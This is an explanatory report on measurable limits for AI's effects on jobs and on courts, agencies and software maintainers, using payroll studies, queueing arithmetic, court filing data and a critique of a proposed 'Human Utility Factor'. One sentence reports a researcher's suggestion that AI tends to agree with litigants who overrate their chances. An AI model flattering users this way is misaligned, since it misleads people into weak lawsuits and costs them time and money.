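Suppose that each month 1,000 people in a region lose their jobs and a fifth of those out of work find new ones. The number out of work settles at 5,000, because a fifth of 5,000 is 1,000, so as many people find jobs each month as lose them.

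| People displaced each month | Share of those out of work who find a job each month | Number out of work in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 20,000 |

A limit on displacement can be calculated in the same way as for an institution trying to keep up with a changing technology. If a region decides that it can support at most 8,000 people out of work, and a fifth of them find jobs each month, the limit is 1,600 people displaced a month. The 8,000 is a choice about what to tolerate, like the social minimum in the Doughnut. The region can also raise the limit by helping people find work faster.

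The main reason to watch re-employment is that it can be very slow. Chinese exports to the United States surged in the 2000s and put many American factories out of business. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson followed the affected areas until 2019. In the most exposed areas, the share of people in work was still depressed nine years after the surge levelled off around 2010, and relatively few people had moved away. Economists had generally expected the workers to move to other industries or towns.

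Later research by the same economists and others found that the number of jobs in these places recovered after 2010. Most of the new jobs, often in services, went to young people and immigrants, and few went to former factory workers. A count of local jobs would therefore have shown a recovery that excluded most of the displaced workers. The national unemployment rate was an even worse guide to how they fared, since it fell to a fifty-year low in 2019.

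AI could displace people on a larger scale. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers (with a range of 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation because of automation and other trends. It also projects that the economy will create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. If this is right, the re-employment rate will depend more on how quickly people can qualify for new jobs than on how many jobs there are.

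The pair has one serious gap, because the displacement rate doesn't count people who have never had a job. Suppose 500 young people in the region also start looking for their first job each month. If a fifth of all those looking for a first job find one each month, 2,500 are searching at any time. If employers hire fewer beginners and only a tenth succeed, the number rises to 5,000, but the displacement rate doesn't change. A sound measure would compare everyone who starts looking for work with everyone who finds it, separately for each age group. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this correction is essential.

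### The 19% gap among young Americans

The most detailed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from Stanford University. It uses payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of other employers, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

The study sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. It then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, to 89 for every 100 workers at the start, and rose by about 10% in the other three, to 110. The study reports a gap of 19% because 89 is 19% less than 110. A year earlier, the gap was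 15%.

Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. Under a limit based only on displacement, conditions would have appeared to improve.

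The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand a task over to its Claude models or work on it with them. Young people's employment declined in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. There was no such decline in occupations where people mostly work with the AI, although newer usage data make this second pattern less clear. A limit on total AI use would not distinguish between the two kinds of use.

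Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and less exposed occupations. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, followed new graduates instead of occupations. Among those whose degree subjects were most exposed to AI, initial employment was down by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Both findings can be true, because a junior analyst's salary may stay the same while fewer graduates become junior analysts. A limit on wage losses would therefore have to be based on people's earnings as well as pay by occupation.

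### Missing jobs in America and France

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report on white-collar jobs of all kinds in the United States by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report extended the growth trend of 2005–19 to the present and compared it with actual employment. The trend predicts about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

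About 800,000 of the missing jobs did not exist in April 2023 either. They represent growth that the 2005–19 trend predicted but that did not happen. The choice of baseline is again a problem, because that period was not necessarily normal for office work and a trend from other years would give a different shortfall.

The report gives more direct evidence on beginners. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI heavily was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the wider economy it had barely changed. The report warns that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Both supporters and critics of AI could doubt RAISE US's neutrality. It exists to deal with job losses from automation, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI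 Foundation among its partners.

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the country's central bank, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

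But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. As in the American payroll data, who gets hired has changed, but there is little sign of a change in the total number of jobs.

### How much of this is due to AI?

The American and French studies rely mainly on comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies as taking this approach, combining measures of AI exposure with employment data and looking for a correlation. But the more exposed occupations also tend to be office jobs that require a degree and can be done from home, and employers' demand for such jobs has changed for several reasons since 2020.

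Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these reasons. They compared young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and found a gap of about 18 percentage points. The gap didn't change when they adjusted for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, but it halved to about 9 points when they adjusted for the share of workers with a college degree.

It is unclear which of the two figures is closer to AI's effect. The pandemic disrupted education, which may have made recent graduates less useful to employers. If so, the lower figure is closer. But AI is particularly good at using the kind of written knowledge that people learn at university. If that is why employers hire fewer graduates, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

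The timing is also mixed evidence on whether AI caused the decline. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom and came before ChatGPT. A simple return to normal would have stopped there, in late 2022, but the exposed occupations fell to about 17 points below where they had started, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November that year, so it cannot explain any decline that began earlier in 2022.

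The size of the gap also depends on the data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller figure could be due to chance. The payroll sample includes few very small firms and has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole.

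Remote work is another rival explanation. Some researchers think it has made beginners less attractive to employers because they are harder to train at a distance. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs in the French data to the greater ease of automating jobs people can do remotely. In the Stanford data, the gap persists after adjusting for remote work, but another team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the same kind of adjustment narrowed the gap considerably.

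Better data on who uses AI would help. An occupation's exposure measures what AI could do in that occupation, not whether employers use it. Beech (2026) reports in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that American government surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI, and do not link the answers to what happens to their workers. Linked data would let researchers compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't. Even then, AI may not be the cause of job losses at a firm that adopted it, because the firm may already have been planning to shrink.

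Another possible measure is the number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Kandasamy reports that American companies attributed 54,836 announced layoffs to AI in 2025, up from 4,247 in 2023, and that AI was the most common stated reason in March 2026. But a company may tell investors that it is automating rather than admit that its sales are poor, and Rohde observes that managers already use AI as part of their justification for cutting staff. Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

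AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline in youth hiring, but no clear limit can be set because nobody can say how large that part is. If a law capped AI's effect on young people's employment at 15 points, the country would be over the cap under the 18-point estimate and well within it under the 9-point estimate. Like the 90% figure for government debt, the cap would depend on a correlation that a reasonable change in method can halve.

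A government could avoid the problem by limiting job losses from all causes, since people who lose their jobs need new ones whatever the reason. But it could not tell from such a limit whether restricting AI would help.

### The Human Utility Factor

Kandasamy, an independent researcher, published a far more ambitious proposal in July 2026. The paper surveys 32 sets of rules and principles for AI and finds that none contains a numerical limit on the damage that automation may do to an economy. An AI system could pass every test in the European Union's AI Act, for example, and still contribute to mass unemployment. The Human Utility Factor (HUF) is meant to fill this gap with one score, the product of three components:

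HUF = A × W × E

*A* stands for agency, *W* for wellbeing and *E* for economic stability. They depend on *h*, the number of hours in a 40-hour working week that automation takes over, and on *s*, the share of those freed hours that workers gain as time for family and rest. In slightly simplified notation, the components are:

A = [1 − (1 − s)h/55] × ρ × I

W = (1 + ah/7)^m × (1 + bh/8)^n

E = (1 − G)/(1 − G₀) × (1 + φh/40) × ρ

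In the first equation, 55 is the number of hours a worker has left from Monday to Friday after sleep, travel and personal care. *ρ* is the share of people in work, which the paper sets at 0.95. *I* stays at 1 while the real wage is at least 85% of its original value, which is the living-wage floor. Below that floor, *I* falls in proportion to the wage.

In the second, *a* and *b* are the shares of freed time that go to family and to rest, which add up to *s*. A worker starts with 7 hours for family and 8 for rest. The exponents *m* and *n* determine how much extra time adds to wellbeing, and the paper sets both to 0.5.

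In the third, *G* is the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all the income. It starts at *G₀*, which is 0.41 for the United States, and rises by κδ(1 − s)h/40. Here *κ* is how strongly inequality responds to automation (0.02), *δ* is the share of the gains that owners keep (0.6), and *φ* is the productivity gain from full automation (0.066).

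Kandasamy multiplies the components to stop a good result in one from making up for a bad result in another, but multiplying prevents this only if a component falls to zero. Otherwise, doubling wellbeing cancels out halving agency.

The proposed limit is a minimum for *s*, which the paper calls the redistribution threshold:

s* = 1 − φ(1 − G₀)/[κδ + φ(1 − G₀)]

The paper argues that below this share, no amount of automation improves people's lives. It puts the threshold for the United States at about 0.42 and the country's actual level at 0.10, and suggests that a pause or stricter review of further automation may be justified until the country redistributes more.

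### Checking the threshold

The paper's threshold of 0.42 does not follow from its printed numbers. With φ at 0.066 and G₀ at 0.41, φ(1 − G₀) is 0.0389. Adding κδ, which is 0.012, gives 0.0509, so the threshold is 1 − 0.0389/0.0509, or about 0.24. κδ would have to be more than twice its printed value for the threshold to reach 0.42. For Canada, the paper reports 0.34, but the formula gives 0.22.

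The formula also doesn't follow from the HUF. At the threshold, the first hour of automation should leave the score unchanged. For a very small *h*, the proportional changes in the three components per hour are:

- agency: −(1 − s)/55
- wellbeing: ma/7 + nb/8
- economic stability: φ/40 − κδ(1 − s)/[40(1 − G₀)]

The threshold is the value of *s* at which these add up to zero. If freed time goes equally to family and rest, and both weights are 0.5, the threshold is about 0.20.

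The threshold depends on the wellbeing weights, because they determine how fast wellbeing rises from its value of 1 when there is no automation. Kandasamy writes that the threshold does not depend on the weights, because this starting value is 1 whatever the weights are. The table shows the threshold for the United States with different weights and all other settings unchanged.

| Weight on family time and on rest | Redistribution threshold |
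|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 (the paper's value) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 |

At weights of 1.2, the threshold falls below 0.10 and the United States passes. The paper says the weights come from time-use surveys, but it uses the same round number for both. Choosing the weights means judging how much free time is worth compared with income and equality, and that choice can move the threshold almost anywhere.

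The productivity figure in the formula, 0.066, looks like a mistake. Kandasamy takes it from an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist behind the model of knowledge collapse, but reports that estimate as a gain of less than 0.66% over ten years, which is 0.0066 as a fraction. Using 0.0066 raises the threshold from 0.24 to 0.76 in the printed formula and from 0.20 to 0.22 in the full HUF. Kandasamy also expects a lower threshold for very unequal countries such as South Africa, but the formula gives a higher one, about 0.33.

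The HUF doesn't reliably protect wages either. With the settings printed in the paper, the real wage drops below the living-wage floor once automation takes over about 11 hours of work a week, however much free time workers receive. Yet the level of automation the paper finds best for Canada is 20 hours a week, at which the wage is 72% of its original value, below the floor of 85%.

In Kandasamy's own simulations, the HUF score could also be high while wages were below the floor. In one set, simulated companies, workers and governments followed rules derived from the formulas. They ended up close to the predicted optimum, as expected, because the companies' rule was to move towards it. In another set, AI agents learned by trial and error, with the HUF as their reward. Under American conditions, they mostly automated between 25 and 40 hours a week and reached higher scores than the formulas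 had predicted. People had plenty of free time, but wages were below the floor. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. That is sensible, but it means the score is of little use as a limit.

An even more basic obstacle to using it for jobs is that the formula holds the share of people in work, *ρ*, constant. In the formula, automation therefore shortens everyone's working week but never puts anyone out of work. The paper's main stated concern is mass displacement, but its limit would be the same whether automation eliminated no jobs or ten million.

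It is also hard to see how a government would measure *s*. The formula defines it as a share of freed hours, but the paper proposes estimating it from spending on job programmes and how many workers collective agreements cover. A country could double its spending on retraining without giving anyone more time with their family.

### The Sahm rule

A much simpler labour-market trigger already exists. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a way to detect recessions early, so that the government could start sending money to households without waiting for a political decision. Her rule compares the average unemployment rate of the last three months with the lowest such average of the previous twelve months. A rise of at least 0.5 percentage points, for example from 4.0% to 4.5%, sets off the trigger and means the economy is probably in a recession.

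Like a planetary boundary, Sahm's half-point rise in unemployment is a chosen line, and nothing special happens to an economy when it crosses it. Sahm chose half a point because a rise of that size had reliably separated recessions from ordinary fluctuations in past data. The rule works because anyone can calculate it from published figures, and because she could test it on half a century of recessions.

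The Sahm rule gave a false signal in the summer of 2024, when the rise in the unemployment rate exceeded half a percentage point but no recession followed. Sahm explained that part of the increase came from people entering the labour force, many of them immigrants, rather than from people losing their jobs.

If AI caused sudden and widespread layoffs, the Sahm rule would probably detect them within a few months. The rule would not show that AI was responsible, but a government that only wanted to support people's incomes would not need to know the cause.

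The rule is much less suited to what the studies of 2026 describe. The American labour force has about 170 million people. If all 700,000 white-collar jobs lost since April 2023 had disappeared within one year, and everyone affected had become unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points, too little to trigger the rule. The decline actually took more than three years. Because the rule covers only twelve months, unemployment could rise by 0.4 points a year for five years, or 2 points in total, without triggering it. The rule would also miss graduates who take worse jobs and towns that fail to recover while the rest of the country does well.

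An AI version of the Sahm rule could track the gap in hiring of young people between more and less exposed occupations, and compare it with the gap on a fixed starting date so that a slow decline would add up. Crossing the threshold would justify investigating the cause but would not prove that AI was responsible. The threshold would be hard to choose because there is no earlier AI shock to test it on. Sahm could check half a percentage point against many past recessions, but the first figure for AI would be little better than a guess.

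## At what point does AI overload courts, agencies and other institutions?

An institution is overloaded when work arrives faster than it can handle it at its usual quality. Many institutions already record how fast work arrives and how fast they handle it, so nobody has to infer the threshold from past collapses. That makes overload a firmer basis for a limit than the loss of shared knowledge, where the tipping point depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. In 2025, American federal courts received almost 80% more cases involving people without lawyers than in an average year before ChatGPT, and they were not visibly overloaded. The threshold depends on budgets and rules at least as much as on AI.

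### When a queue gets out of hand

Institutional capacity is the amount of work of a given quality that a court, agency or similar body can handle in a given time. Take an office that can clear 100 cases a week. In the simplest model of a queue,

average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are in cases a week and the time includes waiting as well as the work itself.

| Arrivals a week | Average time in the system | Average number of open cases | Time to work off 100 extra cases |
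|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks | 4 | 5 weeks |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 19 | 20 weeks |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 | 100 weeks |
| 110 | Grows without end | Grows by about 520 a year | Never |

Cases wait even when the office has spare capacity, because they arrive unevenly. Staff fall behind in busy weeks and can't work ahead in quiet ones. When spare capacity is small, the backlog from each busy spell takes a long time to clear. Going from 80 to 95 arrivals adds 0.15 weeks to the average wait, but going from 95 to 99 adds 0.8 weeks. The last column of the table shows the same slowing of recovery that ecologists look for as a warning of a tipping point.

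The threshold is the institution's capacity, 100 arrivals a week. If people will accept an average of 0.2 weeks from arrival to completion, the boundary is 95 arrivals a week. More generally, if they will accept an average of *T* weeks, the boundary is capacity − 1/*T*.

Such a limit also meets most of the five conditions for a limit on AI. An office can count its arrivals consistently, extra arrivals directly lengthen its queue, and the limit does not depend on an ideal past or a national average.

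### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that staff always work at the same pace, and that nobody gives up waiting. Real cases often come in waves, for example when a complaint template spreads online, and waits are then longer than the formula predicts. Offices also take urgent cases first, which protects the people in those cases but makes others wait longer.

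The size of the cases matters as much as their number. If each case takes 10% more work, the office can clear only about 91 a week instead of 100. With arrivals still at 90 a week, the average time rises from 0.1 weeks to 1.1. This matters because AI can make a complaint longer as easily as it can produce another one.

Staff also react to pressure. If they spend a tenth less time on each case, they can clear 111 a week and the queue looks healthy, but they may make more mistakes.

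In the basic model, overload is reversible. Once arrivals fall back to 95 a week, below the limit of 100, the backlog shrinks by five cases a week. But a backlog can also create more work. Suppose 95 cases arrive each week, and 2% of the people waiting send a weekly enquiry that takes as much work as a case. With 250 people waiting, the five enquiries use up all the spare capacity. Above 250, the backlog grows even though new cases remain below the limit, so a temporary surge could push the office past a true tipping point.

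### More lawsuits without lawyers

The best data on AI and institutional workload come from American federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone who represented themselves (pro se). In the year to September 2025, that share reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases reached 41,490, up from an average of about 23,200 a year.

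Almost all of the increase in self-represented cases came from people who sued, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The increase was concentrated in kinds of cases where people often represented themselves before AI, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and there was hardly any in patent or product liability cases. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before ChatGPT.

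The cases also produced more paperwork. By spring 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (records of filings and orders) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the larger number of cases. Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, probably in part because lawyers use AI too.

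A separate study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), reached similar conclusions using a different approach. Cohen-Sasson, of the University of Miami, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI conference.

| | Shah and Levy | Cohen-Sasson |
|---|---|---|
| Civil cases | Over 4.5 million | About 2.8 million |
| Self-represented share before ChatGPT | About 11% | 11.3% |
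| Self-represented share afterwards | 16.8% in fiscal year 2025 | 16.9% on average; 22.3% in the last quarter |
| Complaints checked for AI text | 1,600, including lawyers' | 12,842, all self-represented, in two broad categories |
| Share with signs of AI | 18% in early 2026 | 13.9% of freely written complaints since ChatGPT, after subtracting false alarms |

The 16.8% and 16.9% figures are not directly comparable because the first covers a single year and the second almost three. Their data sources also differ. Shah and Levy took the 16.8% from the court administration's yearly table, while a case-level database they also used gives 19.9% for the same year. The table and the database both show a rise of about six percentage points since before ChatGPT, so a limit based on the change would be more robust than one based on the level.

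The two studies also looked for AI text in different ways. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year through a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019–2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints on how even their sentence lengths were, how varied their vocabulary was, and how often they used words common in AI text. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so the 13.9% is only the increase since then. Both methods miss people who used AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

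State courts, rather than federal courts, handle nearly all American cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

### Is AI bringing people to court?

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has risen, and people who fall behind on their bills often can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, which left more people to sue for themselves. The response also questions whether AI detectors work on legal text. It wrongly says that people without lawyers filed all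 1,600 complaints, but its main objection doesn't depend on that.

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. Tashea adds that nobody has shown that AI brings cases to court that would otherwise have stayed out.

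The recent increase is much larger than 13% and happened almost everywhere at once, so AI probably explains a good part of it, though how much is unknown. AI's share of the increase is also unclear in other courts. Colorado's federal court expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, and Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes this to immigration petitions as well as AI-assisted suits. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 self-represented cases to judges in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), the court's figures do not show a link between the rise and AI.

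A limit on workload, like one on job losses, can cover all causes, because a judge has to read a complaint whether a person or an AI wrote it. But restricting AI would not reduce a surge caused by debt or immigration policy.

Overload can also spread from one institution to another, as when a backlog at an agency adds to a court's workload. In Vermont, self-represented federal cases rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from immigrants who had waited a long time for a decision from the immigration agency and wanted a judge to order one. Shah and Levy found an online guide whose author had drafted such a suit with Microsoft's AI assistant and paid a lawyer $150 to check it.

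### Have the courts reached their limit?

By the simplest test, AI has not overloaded the courts. Self-represented cases filed since ChatGPT's release are as likely to end within 180 days as those from 2015–2019. This is less surprising given that such cases are a minority and that total civil filings in 2025 were only about 14% above their earlier average.

But steady case lengths don't prove that nothing has changed. The number of federal judges has barely grown for decades, and only Congress can add more. If the same judges finish more cases in the same time, they either had time to spare, are working longer, or are giving each case less attention. Data on case lengths can't show which.

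Some judges' frustration is easier to document. Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, said in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

### Better access to justice

Each extra case also means that someone has been able to reach a court. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected his son, but none would take the case. He and his son used AI to sue without a lawyer, and Law360 Pulse reports that he has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. In the same article, an Ohio defence lawyer describes a woman who filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, probably with AI. The court threw out her case, though the defence lawyer thought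 she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

Overall, the results of self-represented cases have changed little. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints with and without signs of AI since ChatGPT's release. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged cases were more likely to end before the defendant answered. The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges at this stage look mainly for facts that support a plausible claim. Flagged cases also had a lower win rate (6.4% versus 8.4%), but the 6.4% comes from only 47 judgments, so the difference means little.

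These two sets of results are compatible. If about 14% of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which a comparison of all cases before and after ChatGPT could easily miss. People with weak claims may turn to AI because they find it harder to hire a lawyer, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes complaints worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI removes the effort that used to discourage weak claims, and that it tends to agree with users who overrate their chances.

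However, looking only at shares can obscure the benefit. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. There were between two and three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Neither study measured what the settlements were worth or how much work the dismissals took, and both are needed to judge whether the additional settlements justified the additional work.

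Poorer people may not be the main beneficiaries. Courts waive the filing fee for those who can't pay it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But 79% of the flagged complaints came from people new to the sample, compared with 70% of the others, so a few habitual litigants do not explain the surge.

### Agentic flooding of government services

Researchers have begun to look for similar surges across government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web and use other tools.

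A search of public information on 13 areas of government in 12 countries, done with the help of a language model, produced 2,288 candidate services. A person checked every case. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or another reputable source who attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 countries met all three conditions. Officials attributed the change to AI in 69% of those cases.

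In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text with little effort and did the rest by hand. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they receive are over 4,000 pages long.

Schmitz and colleagues have good reasons for not claiming that AI caused the rise in demand. Demand for public services also depends on the economy and policy changes, and in some of their cases it began to rise before ChatGPT existed. They also selected cases in which somebody had already blamed AI, so the collection can't show how often AI is responsible. It probably undercounts cases too, because officials notice a strangely polished letter more easily than an online form filled in by AI. Since the definition of flooding requires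 AI to be the cause, all 84 cases are only potential cases of flooding.

AI is most likely to overload services where a successful request is worth a lot of money and difficult paperwork used to keep people away. Courts and tax offices are the main examples. Dutch homeowners, for instance, can lower their taxes by objecting to the official value of their house. A simple service with a fixed form and one application a year is much safer, because AI can't add many requests or make them longer.

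So far the strain has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most flooding, though often by making services harder to use.

Reports from Britain show why the number of requests is a poor guide to workload. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of Guardian reporting, says that Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. But lawyers in local government say that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and one ran to about 200 pages. If requests rose by 5% and each took 20% more work, the total workload would rise by 26%. Newport City Council in Wales also reports growing "volume and complexity", according to Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (2026).

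### Software flaws found faster than fixed

Software maintainers face the same imbalance. AI can now find security flaws in large amounts of code, but someone still has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and another 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the combined total, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

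Part of this gap is ordinary delay, since a flaw reported last week is unlikely to be fixed yet. To tell whether maintainers are over their limit, one would need to compare how many reports they receive each month with how many they resolve.

Software flaws exist before anyone reports them, unlike the work a lawsuit creates for a court, so a growing list of reports may mean that software is becoming safer. But attackers can use similar AI to find the same flaws before they are fixed. Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so which reports are waiting matters more than how many.

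Some software maintainers can fix far more security flaws than others. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, from Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. A volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings cannot work at that scale, even if thousands of companies rely on the program. A single limit for the whole software industry would therefore be useless.

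### Four measures of overload

**Backlog growth** is the number of new cases minus the number completed. It is the most direct sign that an institution has passed its threshold, and most institutions can calculate it from existing records. A single week's figure means little, because an office with capacity for 100 cases a week and an average of 95 arrivals will receive more than 100 in over a quarter of weeks by chance. Over three months, total arrivals should exceed capacity only about 3% of the time. Backlog growth is better measured in hours of work than in cases, because longer complaints take more time to handle. An institution can also shrink its backlog by rejecting cases in bulk, so someone should check how cases end.

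**Time to decision** matters to people waiting for an answer, but it gives late warning. In the queueing example, it barely changes until the office is almost full. Recent figures can also mislead. Shah and Levy describe an imaginary court where half the cases take 6 months and half take 18. Among the newest cases, only the quick ones have finished, so the court seems to have become twice as fast. They avoid this by measuring the share of cases that end within a fixed period. Even then, times can stay level while judges give each case less attention.

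**The error rate** would reveal that kind of hidden overload. It is better to measure it by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases again than by counting successful appeals. AI also makes appeals easier to write, so more of them could succeed even if officials made no more mistakes. For an office with an error rate of around 5%, a sample of 400 cases would give the rate to within about two percentage points. Those 400 cases are almost 8% of what the office can clear in a year, so the reviews would use up some of the capacity they are meant to protect.

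**The share of AI systems tested before use** resembles the measure behind the planetary boundary for novel entities. It would show whether an institution is introducing AI tools faster than it can check them. To calculate it, the institution needs a full list of its AI systems, including those that staff use without permission. Even if every system was tested, suppliers may have changed some of them afterward. The measure also misses most of the flooding described above, which comes from chatbots that the public uses at home.

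Capacity is defined as the amount of work an institution can do at a given quality. The measure closest to this definition is backlog growth in hours, combined with regular checks of the error rate. An institution also needs to track its spare capacity so that it can act before the backlog grows.

### How the limit moves

AI can raise an institution's capacity as well as the demand on it. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools. Wiltshire Council in England is considering AI that summarises long emails and drafts first replies. AI can also help remove work altogether. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool that searches 500 million words of state law for outdated reporting requirements.

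The gain in capacity depends on which part of the job AI can do. Suppose an official spends two hours reading a file and three hours deciding the case. Summaries that halve the reading time cut the total from five hours to four, which raises capacity by 25%, from 100 cases a week to 125. If AI did all the reading and a person still made the decision, capacity would rise by two thirds at most. If capacity rose to 125 but the public's use of AI raised arrivals from 99 to 124 a week, the average time to a decision would still be one week, though 25 more people would get a decision each week.

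Courts have been slower than litigants to use AI because they must follow purchasing and ethics rules and need reliable tools. According to Shah and Levy, current guidance prohibits federal judges from using it to draft opinions. Judges do use it for other things, and *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have tried AI at least once.

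Governments can also move the limit without any technology. Hiring more staff raises capacity but takes money and training. Fees quickly reduce the number of submissions, and Australia has considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. But fees deter poor people most and don't make submissions shorter. A word limit shortens each case without reducing the number of people who can apply, though a complicated case may need the extra pages. Simpler forms and digital identity checks could help the public and staff, but they can take years to introduce.

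### A limit on AI or a budget?

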